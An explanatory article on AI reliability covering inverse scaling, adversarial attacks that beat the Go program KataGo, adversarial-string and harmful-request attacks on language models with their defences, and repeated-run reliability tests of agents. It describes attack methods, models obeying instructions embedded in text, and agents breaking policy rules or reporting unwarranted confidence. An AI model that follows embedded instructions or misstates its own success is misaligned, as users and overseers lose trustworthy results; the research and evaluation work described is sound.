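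"Less reliable" in the paper's title therefore needs some qualification. The newer models were more accurate, and their answers depended less on how the question was phrased, but users had less basis for deciding which answers to trust.

Human checking didn't make up for this. In a second study, participants marked each of the models' answers as correct, wrong or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they recognised as difficult. They caught errors dependably only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which are much easier to check than to solve. Most participants weren't experts, so specialists might do better in their own fields. In later experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, described in Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, people also tended to accept ChatGPT's answers even when the answers were wrong.

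All 32 models date from 2023 or earlier, and none reasoned at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes can show that the failures still happened, but not how often.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The models in that study improved overall as they grew, but on some tasks larger models can do worse than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks, attracted 99 entries, and *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners. The winning tasks were easy for people. Contractors who answered a sample of the questions agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

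The organisers proposed four causes:

| Suspected cause | Example | Typical mistake of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the instructions | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | Ends it with "fonder" |
| The model imitates human errors | Judge a valid argument of a type that people often get wrong | Calls it invalid |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Say what a beagle is *not* | Chooses "dog" |
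| The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading | Judge a bet by its odds, after examples in which every good bet won | Judges it by whether it won |

The beagle question shows how accuracy can fall and then rise as models get larger, forming a U shape on a chart of accuracy against size. A small model can't handle the format, so it guesses and is right about half the time. A larger one has learned that a beagle is a dog but ignores the "not", so it is wrong nearly every time. A still larger model might account for the "not" and answer correctly.

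Some of the tasks did follow that pattern. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested all 11 on Google's PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and still got worse on four. Adding one solved example to the prompt made performance on those four level off or start to rise.

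McKenzie and colleagues point out that the larger versions of PaLM still did worse than the small ones on three of the six tasks where scores recovered. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the logic task, but it scored lower than every GPT-3 model when it had to give a familiar saying a new ending.

On one task, models got better as they grew, then worse. They had to repeat or capitalise a sentence and ignore any instructions inside it, but the larger models started following those instructions. As with emergent abilities, extrapolating from the smaller models would have given a wrong prediction for the larger ones.

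The contest results don't show that small models understood more. In the logic task, the correct answer was always "yes", so a model could have scored 100% by always answering yes. The organisers also awarded none of the larger prizes, partly because no entry made a strong enough case that the failure it identified would matter in the real world.

Later researchers found inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks too. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) compared larger and smaller versions of 19 models that answer questions about images. The larger version did noticeably worse in 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%). For instance, Molmo 2 scored 79% on a jigsaw task with 4 billion parameters but only 59% with 8 billion.

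Many of the 375 cases could be chance. Only 133 would pass a standard significance test on their own, and a search through 10,000 comparisons will turn up some flukes. The 13 kinds of question that caused trouble in at least three of the four model families are more convincing evidence. The researchers had also turned off step-by-step reasoning, and leaving it on might have prevented some of the errors. For text questions, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse on 7.7% of standard benchmark problems, and attributes this to overthinking brought on by the prompt. If that is right, those models were able to solve the problems and might do so with a different prompt.

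### What is left in the models of late 2026

Humanity's First Exam gives the best recent evidence on how often large language models miss easy questions. The five best models it tested rarely failed on a single try, but they averaged only 86% when a family of four similar questions counted as correct only if all sixteen attempts were right. Kelly and colleagues also report that the remaining failures are spread very unevenly across categories.

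The best models now rarely fail at easy arithmetic, sorting and letter puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 98.3% of these questions correctly on all sixteen attempts, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models did so on 97.5%. The questions overlap with the additions and anagrams in the 2024 study, so the best models now come close to the safe area that Zhou and colleagues couldn't find.

That result depends on letting the models reason first. When the researchers set one of those models, Gemini 4 Carbon, to use little reasoning, its score in the category fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. A company that turns reasoning down to save money could bring the problem back.

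Images are much harder, and errors in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning hardly helped with images. Gemini 4 Carbon got all sixteen attempts right on 66.8% of the visual families with little reasoning and 69.9% with a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90.2%, so not every leading model has poor vision.

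People's sense of difficulty is a poor predictor of model accuracy across these categories. Human raters did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical ones, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The 2024 study found the opposite relationship, but it compared questions within a single task, such as additions with few or many carries. The two results can both be true. A longer sum is harder for people and models alike, but a user can't assume that a model will count the keys in a photograph correctly just because the task looks easier than a long sum.

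A model's success on one question is also weak evidence that it will answer close variants correctly. When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a family of four variants, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A customer who tried only the other three would probably have concluded that the models could do the task.

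The contest's "fonder" mistake also still occurs. In about 8% of its wrong answers, the model either gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle that the researchers had altered or accepted a false premise.

On this test, 95% of the failed attempts were wrong answers and only 3% were refusals, which came from safety filters on Anthropic's models. A model has little reason to decline an easy question, so factual questions that it may not know the answer to are a better test of whether it will decline. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining. It also reports wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't correct, which is almost the same measure that the 2024 study used.

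That share is now as low as 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, is at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall score and answers 79% of the questions correctly, but its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong, so wrong answers make up more than half of its responses that aren't correct. A leading model and a tiny one can both have a low share, so size alone doesn't determine it. Developers can evidently train models of very different sizes to decline to answer, although a model could also get a low share by declining nearly everything.

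### Questions chosen because a model failed them

An obvious objection to Humanity's First Exam is that it selected for failures. It kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, which gave each question 20 chances to qualify. If every attempt had a 2% risk of an error, 33% of ordinary questions would qualify (1 − 0.98²⁰), and questions with a higher risk would qualify more often.

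The objection is right about frequency, and leading models probably score well above 86% on everyday easy questions. To estimate how far above, we would need to know how many questions Kelly and colleagues discarded because every model got them right, but they report only the 321 they kept.

The selection of questions doesn't explain away the failures, though. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. If the earlier failures had been bad luck, these newer models should have had little trouble. They still failed, often on the same questions as one another, which suggests that the questions expose weaknesses that different companies' models share.

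The selection also helped the human raters. The researchers kept a question only if at least three of four raters got it right, which raised the raters' accuracy from 80.3% to 90.8%. A person who was right 90.8% of the time, and whose mistakes were independent, would meet the standard of sixteen correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time. Real mistakes probably aren't independent, but the calculation is a reason not to assume that people would score near 100%.

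Progress on the same questions has been fast. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 54.2% of them correctly in all sixteen attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol 79.1% and GPT-6.2 Sol 86.9%. The selection of questions may exaggerate this improvement somewhat, because one of the five models used to choose them was GPT-5.5, a close relative of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Evidence from tasks chosen for reasons other than model failures is more limited, but it supports the same conclusion. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 evaluation, ran 12 models three times each on a medical assessment task. Most were highly accurate when they finished the task, but several that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another.

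## Go programs that beat champions and lose to a simple strategy

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, is stronger than any human. In 2022 researchers found a strategy that beat it in nearly every game, even though amateurs can defeat that strategy. An opponent can trigger KataGo's weakness on purpose, whereas language models can miss easy questions by accident.

### How KataGo learns

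In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. For any position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these to look ahead through promising moves and replies, checking the estimate for each new position. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before it moves.

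The network starts out playing at random and has no human games to copy. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how it improves through self-play:

1. KataGo plays games against itself, using the search to choose moves.
2. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the choices the search made, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
3. The better network makes the search better, and KataGo plays more games.

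After 19 days of training and 4.2 million games, KataGo was stronger than ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that had won all 20 of its games against top professionals. Wu enlarged the network in steps during this run. He rated the smallest version as a strong amateur, the next as a strong professional and the two largest as superhuman, so average skill rose with scale.

In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one, but with a two-stone head start. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, a Hong Kong news report, this put Shin about 18 points ahead at the start of the deciding game. Shin also had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

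Self-play leaves a gap, though, because KataGo learns only from positions that come up when it plays itself. If neither side ever builds a certain shape, the training data contains almost no examples of it, and KataGo never loses a game that would correct a wrong judgement about it. Wu added some variety, mostly so that KataGo could analyse amateurs' games. For example, 5% of games gave one side extra stones, and another 5% had very unusual openings. But a few random moves are unlikely to produce a shape that takes dozens of moves to build.

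### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

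At first, the program would have lost every game to a superhuman opponent and learned very little, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved it on to stronger versions and then increased the amount of search KataGo used.

The first program they trained found a trick with the scoring rules for computer Go, which got KataGo to end the game while it was behind. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another program, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training. It won by a different method, which also worked against the normal KataGo without the block:

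| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so more search isn't a practical fix.

The attacker wins by placing a group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring, then surrounding the ring from the outside and capturing it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring and doesn't take them. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, notes that KataGo can remain confident many moves after its position has become hopeless. Its estimates are therefore badly calibrated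 in these games and give an observer no useful warning.

Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. No single ranking by strength can describe these results, and KataGo can have a high rating and still lose to the attacker.

People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the strategy against KataGo and four other leading programs.

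Shin needed two extra stones to beat KataGo, while Pelrine could beat it even after giving it nine. They played different versions of the program under different conditions, but the gap is still very large. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin won the second game by protecting the lead his extra stones gave him, not by exploiting a blind spot.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers had never trained it to resist this kind of attack, so the weakness might have been easy to fix. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence, because the programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a novice can quickly learn to avoid losing the ring.

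One defence was adversarial training, or training a system on examples of attacks. KataGo's developers had begun this in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games (0.08% at first) from hand-written positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained attackers further against the improved KataGo.

The researchers also automated the process as a nine-round arms race. In each round, an attacker learned to beat the current version of KataGo, and KataGo then learned to beat that attacker. The final version rarely lost to any attacker from the earlier rounds, so the researchers trained new attackers against it.

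For the last defence, the researchers trained a new program with a transformer, a design that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring patches. KataGo's developer suspected that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group was safe, and that the rule failed on large rings.

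| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 version | 65% | 4,096 |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Arms race, attacker that continued the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Arms race, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

Every attacker in the table used some form of the ring. Another attacker found a new weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, and took only 6% as much compute to train as KataGo.

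The transformer's losses suggest that the convolutional design wasn't the main cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in nearly all of its own games but fails badly when the groups form rings.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker beat the arms-race version in 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. The original KataGo, also at 4,096 visits, lost 97% of its games to an attacker trained against it. The arms race used 18 times as much compute to find attacks as to learn to resist them, so developers could train against many more attacks if finding them took less compute. The researchers think this might eventually produce a secure Go program.

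Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* by mixing convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 of the original attacker's games, the attack's chance of success fell from 70% to 24%. But they didn't train a new attacker against their network, and KataGo's patched versions also did very well against the old attacker until someone trained that attacker further.

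No one appears to have published a comparable attack on a version of KataGo newer than May 2024, so it isn't clear how well the current program would resist such an attack.

### Whether larger models resist attack better

Go programs are small and specialised, so results from them don't settle whether scale improves robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), using language models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Most of the models had a simple task with a clear right answer, such as deciding whether an email was spam. The attacks added a short string of text that changed the model's answer from right to wrong.

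Increasing size alone made models harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. When models judged whether a film review was positive, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words.

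Adversarial training was much more dependable. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, but each round took so much more compute that they used more in total to reach the same level.

After training on strings at the end of the text, larger models also kept most of their resistance when the string came a little earlier, while small models kept less. When the string came at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably. As in Go, the defence worked well against attacks similar to those in training but poorly against others.

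The researchers then compared what each side has to spend. They worked out how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a model whose developer has spent a given amount on adversarial training. The relationship is roughly

A ∝ Dˢ

where A is the attacker's compute, D is the defender's and s is below 1 for every model size they studied. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides spent four times as much, attacks would succeed more often than before.

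This favours attackers as long as the model stays the same size. But larger models required more attack compute for a given amount of defence, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could gain the advantage if models keep growing, though this extrapolates beyond what they tested.

Canale (*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, 2026) reanalysed their data using a method he had fixed in advance. On the spam task, the compute needed to cut the attack success rate to 10% grew as the model's size to the power of 0.60. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much defence compute, while its original training would take ten times as much. Defence compute fell from about 0.3% of the original training compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

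This is good news for developers, but the exponent is uncertain. The smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly, which may have inflated the amount of training they needed and made the trend look better than it is. The four smallest models shared a training method, but the range of exponents they gave is too wide to settle the matter. Canale also found that after training on a weak, random attack, no model of any size reached the 10% target against the stronger one, so more training on the wrong kind of attack may not help much.

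Attackers can also choose a method that takes less compute. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured the compute needed to get chat models to answer harmful requests. Going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters made one compute-heavy kind of attack take about 20 times as much compute. Much of that increase probably came from running a model 14 times as large. For two lighter kinds of attack, the compute needed rose less than threefold, and both still succeeded at least 94% of the time within ten tries.

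Extra compute while answering may help most when a model already has some resistance to attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found this pattern in models that process both images and text. The Go results look similar, since extra search helped the version that had been through the arms race more than it helped the original. But even that version lost 42% of its games to the strongest attacker at 65,536 visits.

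### Does it matter if ordinary opponents never play this way?

The ring weakness is arguably a curiosity. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before they did. It hardly matters to someone who wants a practice partner or help reviewing their games.

An average score would hardly show this weakness either. Suppose KataGo beats every ordinary opponent but loses 97% of its games to people who know the strategy. If one opponent in 10,000 knows it, KataGo still wins 99.99% of its games, because the average weights each opponent by how often they turn up. Its worst-case performance, meaning its win rate against the most damaging opponent, is 3%.

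The reply works only while nobody has a reason to look for the weakness. Spammers have a reason to look for text that gets past a filter, and once they find it, they can use it in every message. A Go program's past wins give it little protection, because an opponent who has read about the ring can play for it in every game.

A fairer objection is that the attacker had an unusual advantage. It could practise without limit against a frozen copy of KataGo, and a human champion might also have strange weaknesses if someone could practise against them in the same way. Developers can reduce this advantage by updating a system often or limiting how many times a stranger can query it. These measures wouldn't have stopped Pelrine, who learned the strategy by studying game records and also used it to beat Leela Zero, a program the attacker had never trained against.

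A strong average record isn't enough for a system that people have a motive to attack. Developers also need someone to try to break it, and to try again with new attacks after each fix. If KataGo's developers had tested their first patch only against the original attacker, they would have concluded that it worked.

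## Giving an agent the same task several times

An agent can fail a task it completed the day before, even without an opponent like the one that beat KataGo. Most benchmarks can't detect this because they run each task only once. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents the same tasks repeatedly, using 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, to find out whether reliability had improved along with accuracy. They concluded that it had improved only a little, especially on open-ended tasks.

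### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields have measured reliability for decades, and average performance is only part of what they look at. Rabanser and colleagues compared the standards in these fields and found four recurring concerns, which they adapted to AI agents:

| Dimension | Question | Example from engineering |
|---|---|---|
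| Consistency | Does the system behave the same way under the same conditions? | US regulators require flight-critical software to run deterministically |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change somewhat? | Aircraft sensors have to pass tests in extreme temperatures and vibration |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Nuclear regulators model thousands of possible failures |
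| Safety | How much harm do its failures cause? | Aviation aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours |

Predictability here covers an agent's confidence in its own work, not forecasts by developers or users. Robustness covers ordinary changes and faults but not deliberate attacks.

Safety is on the list because equally accurate agents can do very different amounts of damage. Rabanser and colleagues imagine two agents that manage files, each successful on 80% of tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive.

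### Measuring consistency

The most important consistency metric is outcome consistency, which measures whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, the task's score is (2*p* − 1)².

| Successes in 5 runs | *p* | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
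| 0 | 0.0 | 1 |

The formula compares how much the results varied with how much they could have varied. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, the variance of the results is *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the attempts succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². An agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

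An agent that always fails is therefore perfectly consistent, so you can't tell from the consistency score alone whether an agent usually succeeds or usually fails. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, solved 12.9% of the tasks in one benchmark and scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for that test. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest, solved 79.2% and also scored 0.84.

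An earlier preprint of the study calculated this metric incorrectly. According to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the Princeton team's website for the project, the old formula overestimated the variance whenever a task had mixed results. The score came out negative, and the software changed it to zero. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36, so the metric was just the share of tasks on which every run agreed. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the June 2026 version corrects it. Some figures still in circulation predate the correction, including the range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave in *New Paper*, their essay about the preprint.

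Even the corrected score is slightly too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and its average score would be 0.20. An agent with an 80% chance on every task would score about 0.49, still far below the score of 1 for an agent that always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100.

Two other metrics compare the actions an agent takes on different runs, one by their mix and the other by their order. Suppose an agent searches, opens a page, searches again and calculates. On the next run it searches twice, opens a page and calculates. The mix is identical, so the score for mix is 1. Turning one four-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the score for order is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Another metric measures how much cost and time vary between runs, which matters to a company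 that has to budget for thousands of them.

### Calibration and discrimination

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. They scored the replies for calibration, meaning how closely stated confidence matched the actual success rate, and for discrimination, meaning whether the agent was more confident when it had succeeded than when it had failed.

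To calculate discrimination, they paired every success with every failure and measured the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Suppose an agent succeeds on two tasks, with confidence of 90% and 60%, and fails on two others, with confidence of 70% and 40%. The success has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so discrimination is 0.75. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5.

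An agent can discriminate well even if it is badly calibrated. If it reports 99% confidence on tasks it completes and 95% on tasks it fails, the numbers are far too high, but a company could still accept the tasks rated 99% and have someone check the rest.

The predictability score in the overall results is the Brier score, which combines the two. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that reports 90% confidence has a squared gap of 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

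### The tests

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each worked as an agent on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that call for web browsing, reading files or running code. People typically get more than 90% of them right. The second was the airline half of τ-bench, limited to the 26 tasks that had passed a check for errors.

The researchers ran several versions of each test:

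- **Repetition.** The agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice where a model allowed it, so these runs probably varied less than they would in normal use.
- **Rewording.** GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. A question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
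- **Faults.** Each time the agent used a tool, there was a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
- **Changed formats.** The tools returned the same information in a different form, for example "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

The robustness score is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness.

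Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of that average, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still get a high score. To calculate their safety score, they multiply the chance of breaking a rule by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the result from 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench runs, with an average severity of 0.6 out of 1, which gives a score of 0.96.

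### What two years of new models changed

Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy rose from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku to 80.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the overall reliability score rose from 0.69 to 0.85.

This gain may not be small. The share of failed tasks fell by about three quarters, and the gap to a perfect reliability score halved. Robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, was already 0.92 for Claude 3 Haiku and had little room to rise. The two scales measure different things, so comparing their slopes on a chart can't establish how far one lags behind the other.

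The breakdown is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. Between those two models, consistency rose from 0.72 to 0.77 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.97. Predictability rose from 0.43 to 0.81, which accounts for about four fifths of the overall gain.

Much of that rise in predictability probably came from higher accuracy. An agent that always reported its own average success rate, whatever the task, would have a Brier score of 0.75 if it succeeded half the time, 0.84 at 80% and 0.91 at 90%, even though its confidence wouldn't distinguish its failures from its successes. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they designed their metrics so that gains in accuracy wouldn't automatically raise reliability. The Brier score doesn't fully meet that aim, and without it the improvement in reliability would look even smaller.

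Progress also differed by benchmark, with agents improving moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, GPT-5.5 had a reliability score of 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA. Another agent had a higher reliability score on GAIA, 0.82, although it solved only 25.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 62.8%. The researchers suggest that agents are more reliable on τ-bench because the agent has a small set of tools and a fixed database. On GAIA it has the whole web to search, and a slightly different first search can lead to a completely different series of steps. The researchers note that differences in difficulty or test procedure might also explain the gap.

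### Larger models were often less consistent

Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and doesn't always use the same one.

A more mundane explanation is that small models fail the same tasks every time, and the formula counts that as consistency. This probably explains part of the pattern. On GAIA, some agents became more consistent as the questions got harder, and the researchers attributed this to consistent failure.

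It can't explain every case, though. On τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model built for speed and low cost, scored 0.86 for outcome consistency, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.79. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page for Google shows that they were almost equally accurate, at 80.8% and 82.1%. But with only 26 tasks, the consistency gap amounts to about two tasks on which Pro's results were mixed and Flash's weren't.

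The benchmark is too small to support such fine distinctions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.829 on τ-bench and its predecessor GPT-5.2 scored 0.795, a difference of one task. The tracker's figures for these models also imply three runs of each task, not the five the paper describes. For instance, GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs.

Agents repeated their mix of actions more consistently than the order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the mix and 0.53 for the order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and think it reflects unstable planning. Some of the gap comes from how the metrics are defined, since any change in the mix also changes the sequence, while a change in order can leave the mix the same. Resource use also varied a lot. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for its consistency on GAIA, which means the spread between runs was typically about half the average.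 An agent with scores like these may still give the right answer every time, but its work is harder to audit and budget for.

Models that reason at length before answering were more reliable overall than those that don't, but their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy. They were not clearly more consistent on τ-bench.

### Confident in the wrong places

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

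Calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse, as two of Google's models show. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.63 for calibration and 0.77 for discrimination, while the much more accurate Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.79 and 0.57. The newer model's confidence is closer to its average success rate but less useful for identifying which answers are wrong.

Better calibration doesn't always mean that a model has become more realistic about itself. If an agent reports 100% confidence on every task, its calibration score equals its accuracy, because the gap between what it claims and what it achieves is exactly its failure rate. It can raise that score just by failing less often. The τ-bench results look like this for some models but not for others:

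| Agent | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Both Gemini models have calibration scores almost identical to their accuracy, and discrimination close to chance. We would expect this from agents that claim near-certainty about everything, and Rabanser and colleagues report severe overconfidence on this benchmark. GPT-5.5, however, has a calibration score well above its accuracy, according to Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. Its discrimination is also much better than GPT-5.2's, which is 0.57 on the *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page. A company could use GPT-5.5's confidence to help decide which conversations a person should review,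 but Gemini 3.5 Flash's would be almost no help.

Asking an agent to rate its confidence as a number is a crude measure. Training a separate program to predict failures, or examining the model's internal activity, might work better. Rabanser and colleagues chose the simple method because most customers of these companies have no access to a model's internals.

### Rewording was harder than broken tools

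On GAIA, 13 of the 15 agents kept at least 97% of their normal accuracy when the researchers injected faults. Only four kept at least 90% when GPT-4o reworded the instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69%. The researchers found it counterintuitive that rewording did more harm than faults, since a server error seems more serious than a typo.

However, the fault test was milder than its 20% rate suggests. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the software worked this way, the agent saw an error on only about 2% of its calls, and over 20 calls it would have about a 35% chance of seeing at least one error. High scores on this test are therefore fairly weak evidence that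 agents can cope with broken tools.

The rewording test may have been harsher than intended. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep all the information in each instruction, but the filtering they describe only tidies the formatting and drops very short rewordings. One published example, from a setting they did not use for the main results, changes a request with "3 checked bags" into one from a passenger who will have three bags "with me", which an airline would treat differently. If some rewordings in the main tests lost details in the same way, the test penalized agents for changes in the instructions.

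Even so, the agents can be compared, because they all faced the same kinds of rewording. On GAIA, one agent lost no accuracy and another lost a third. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 kept 87% of its accuracy and GPT-5.5 kept all of it. Rabanser and colleagues think rewording lowers accuracy less on τ-bench because an agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few valid actions to choose from.

Newer models also broke fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one in 64% of its τ-bench runs (Holistic Agent Leaderboard, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*), about ten times GPT-5.5's rate. The most common violation across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. GPT-4o judged these cases, and nobody has checked its judgements against people's on a large scale. There were also far too few runs to rule out rare disasters. Even 130 independent runs without a serious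 failure would be compatible with a failure rate of one in 43.

### When the answer key is wrong

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for the corrected τ-bench test lists the main kinds of error in the 24 airline tasks that the researchers left out. Some answer keys have the wrong passenger details. Others require the agent to cancel a flight when the airline's policy forbids it, or to book travel for a past date.

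These errors made agents look much worse than they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate was 52.8% on the full set and 71.8% on the 26 sound tasks, and its calibration score rose from 0.56 to 0.77. An agent that solves a task correctly and reports 95% confidence will look overconfident if its answer is marked wrong, so some of the overconfidence in older results came from errors in the benchmark.

Removing the faulty tasks didn't reliably improve consistency, and the formula helps to explain why. If an agent solves a task five times but the answer key marks every attempt wrong, its consistency score is still 1, because the formula gives five failures the same score as five successes.

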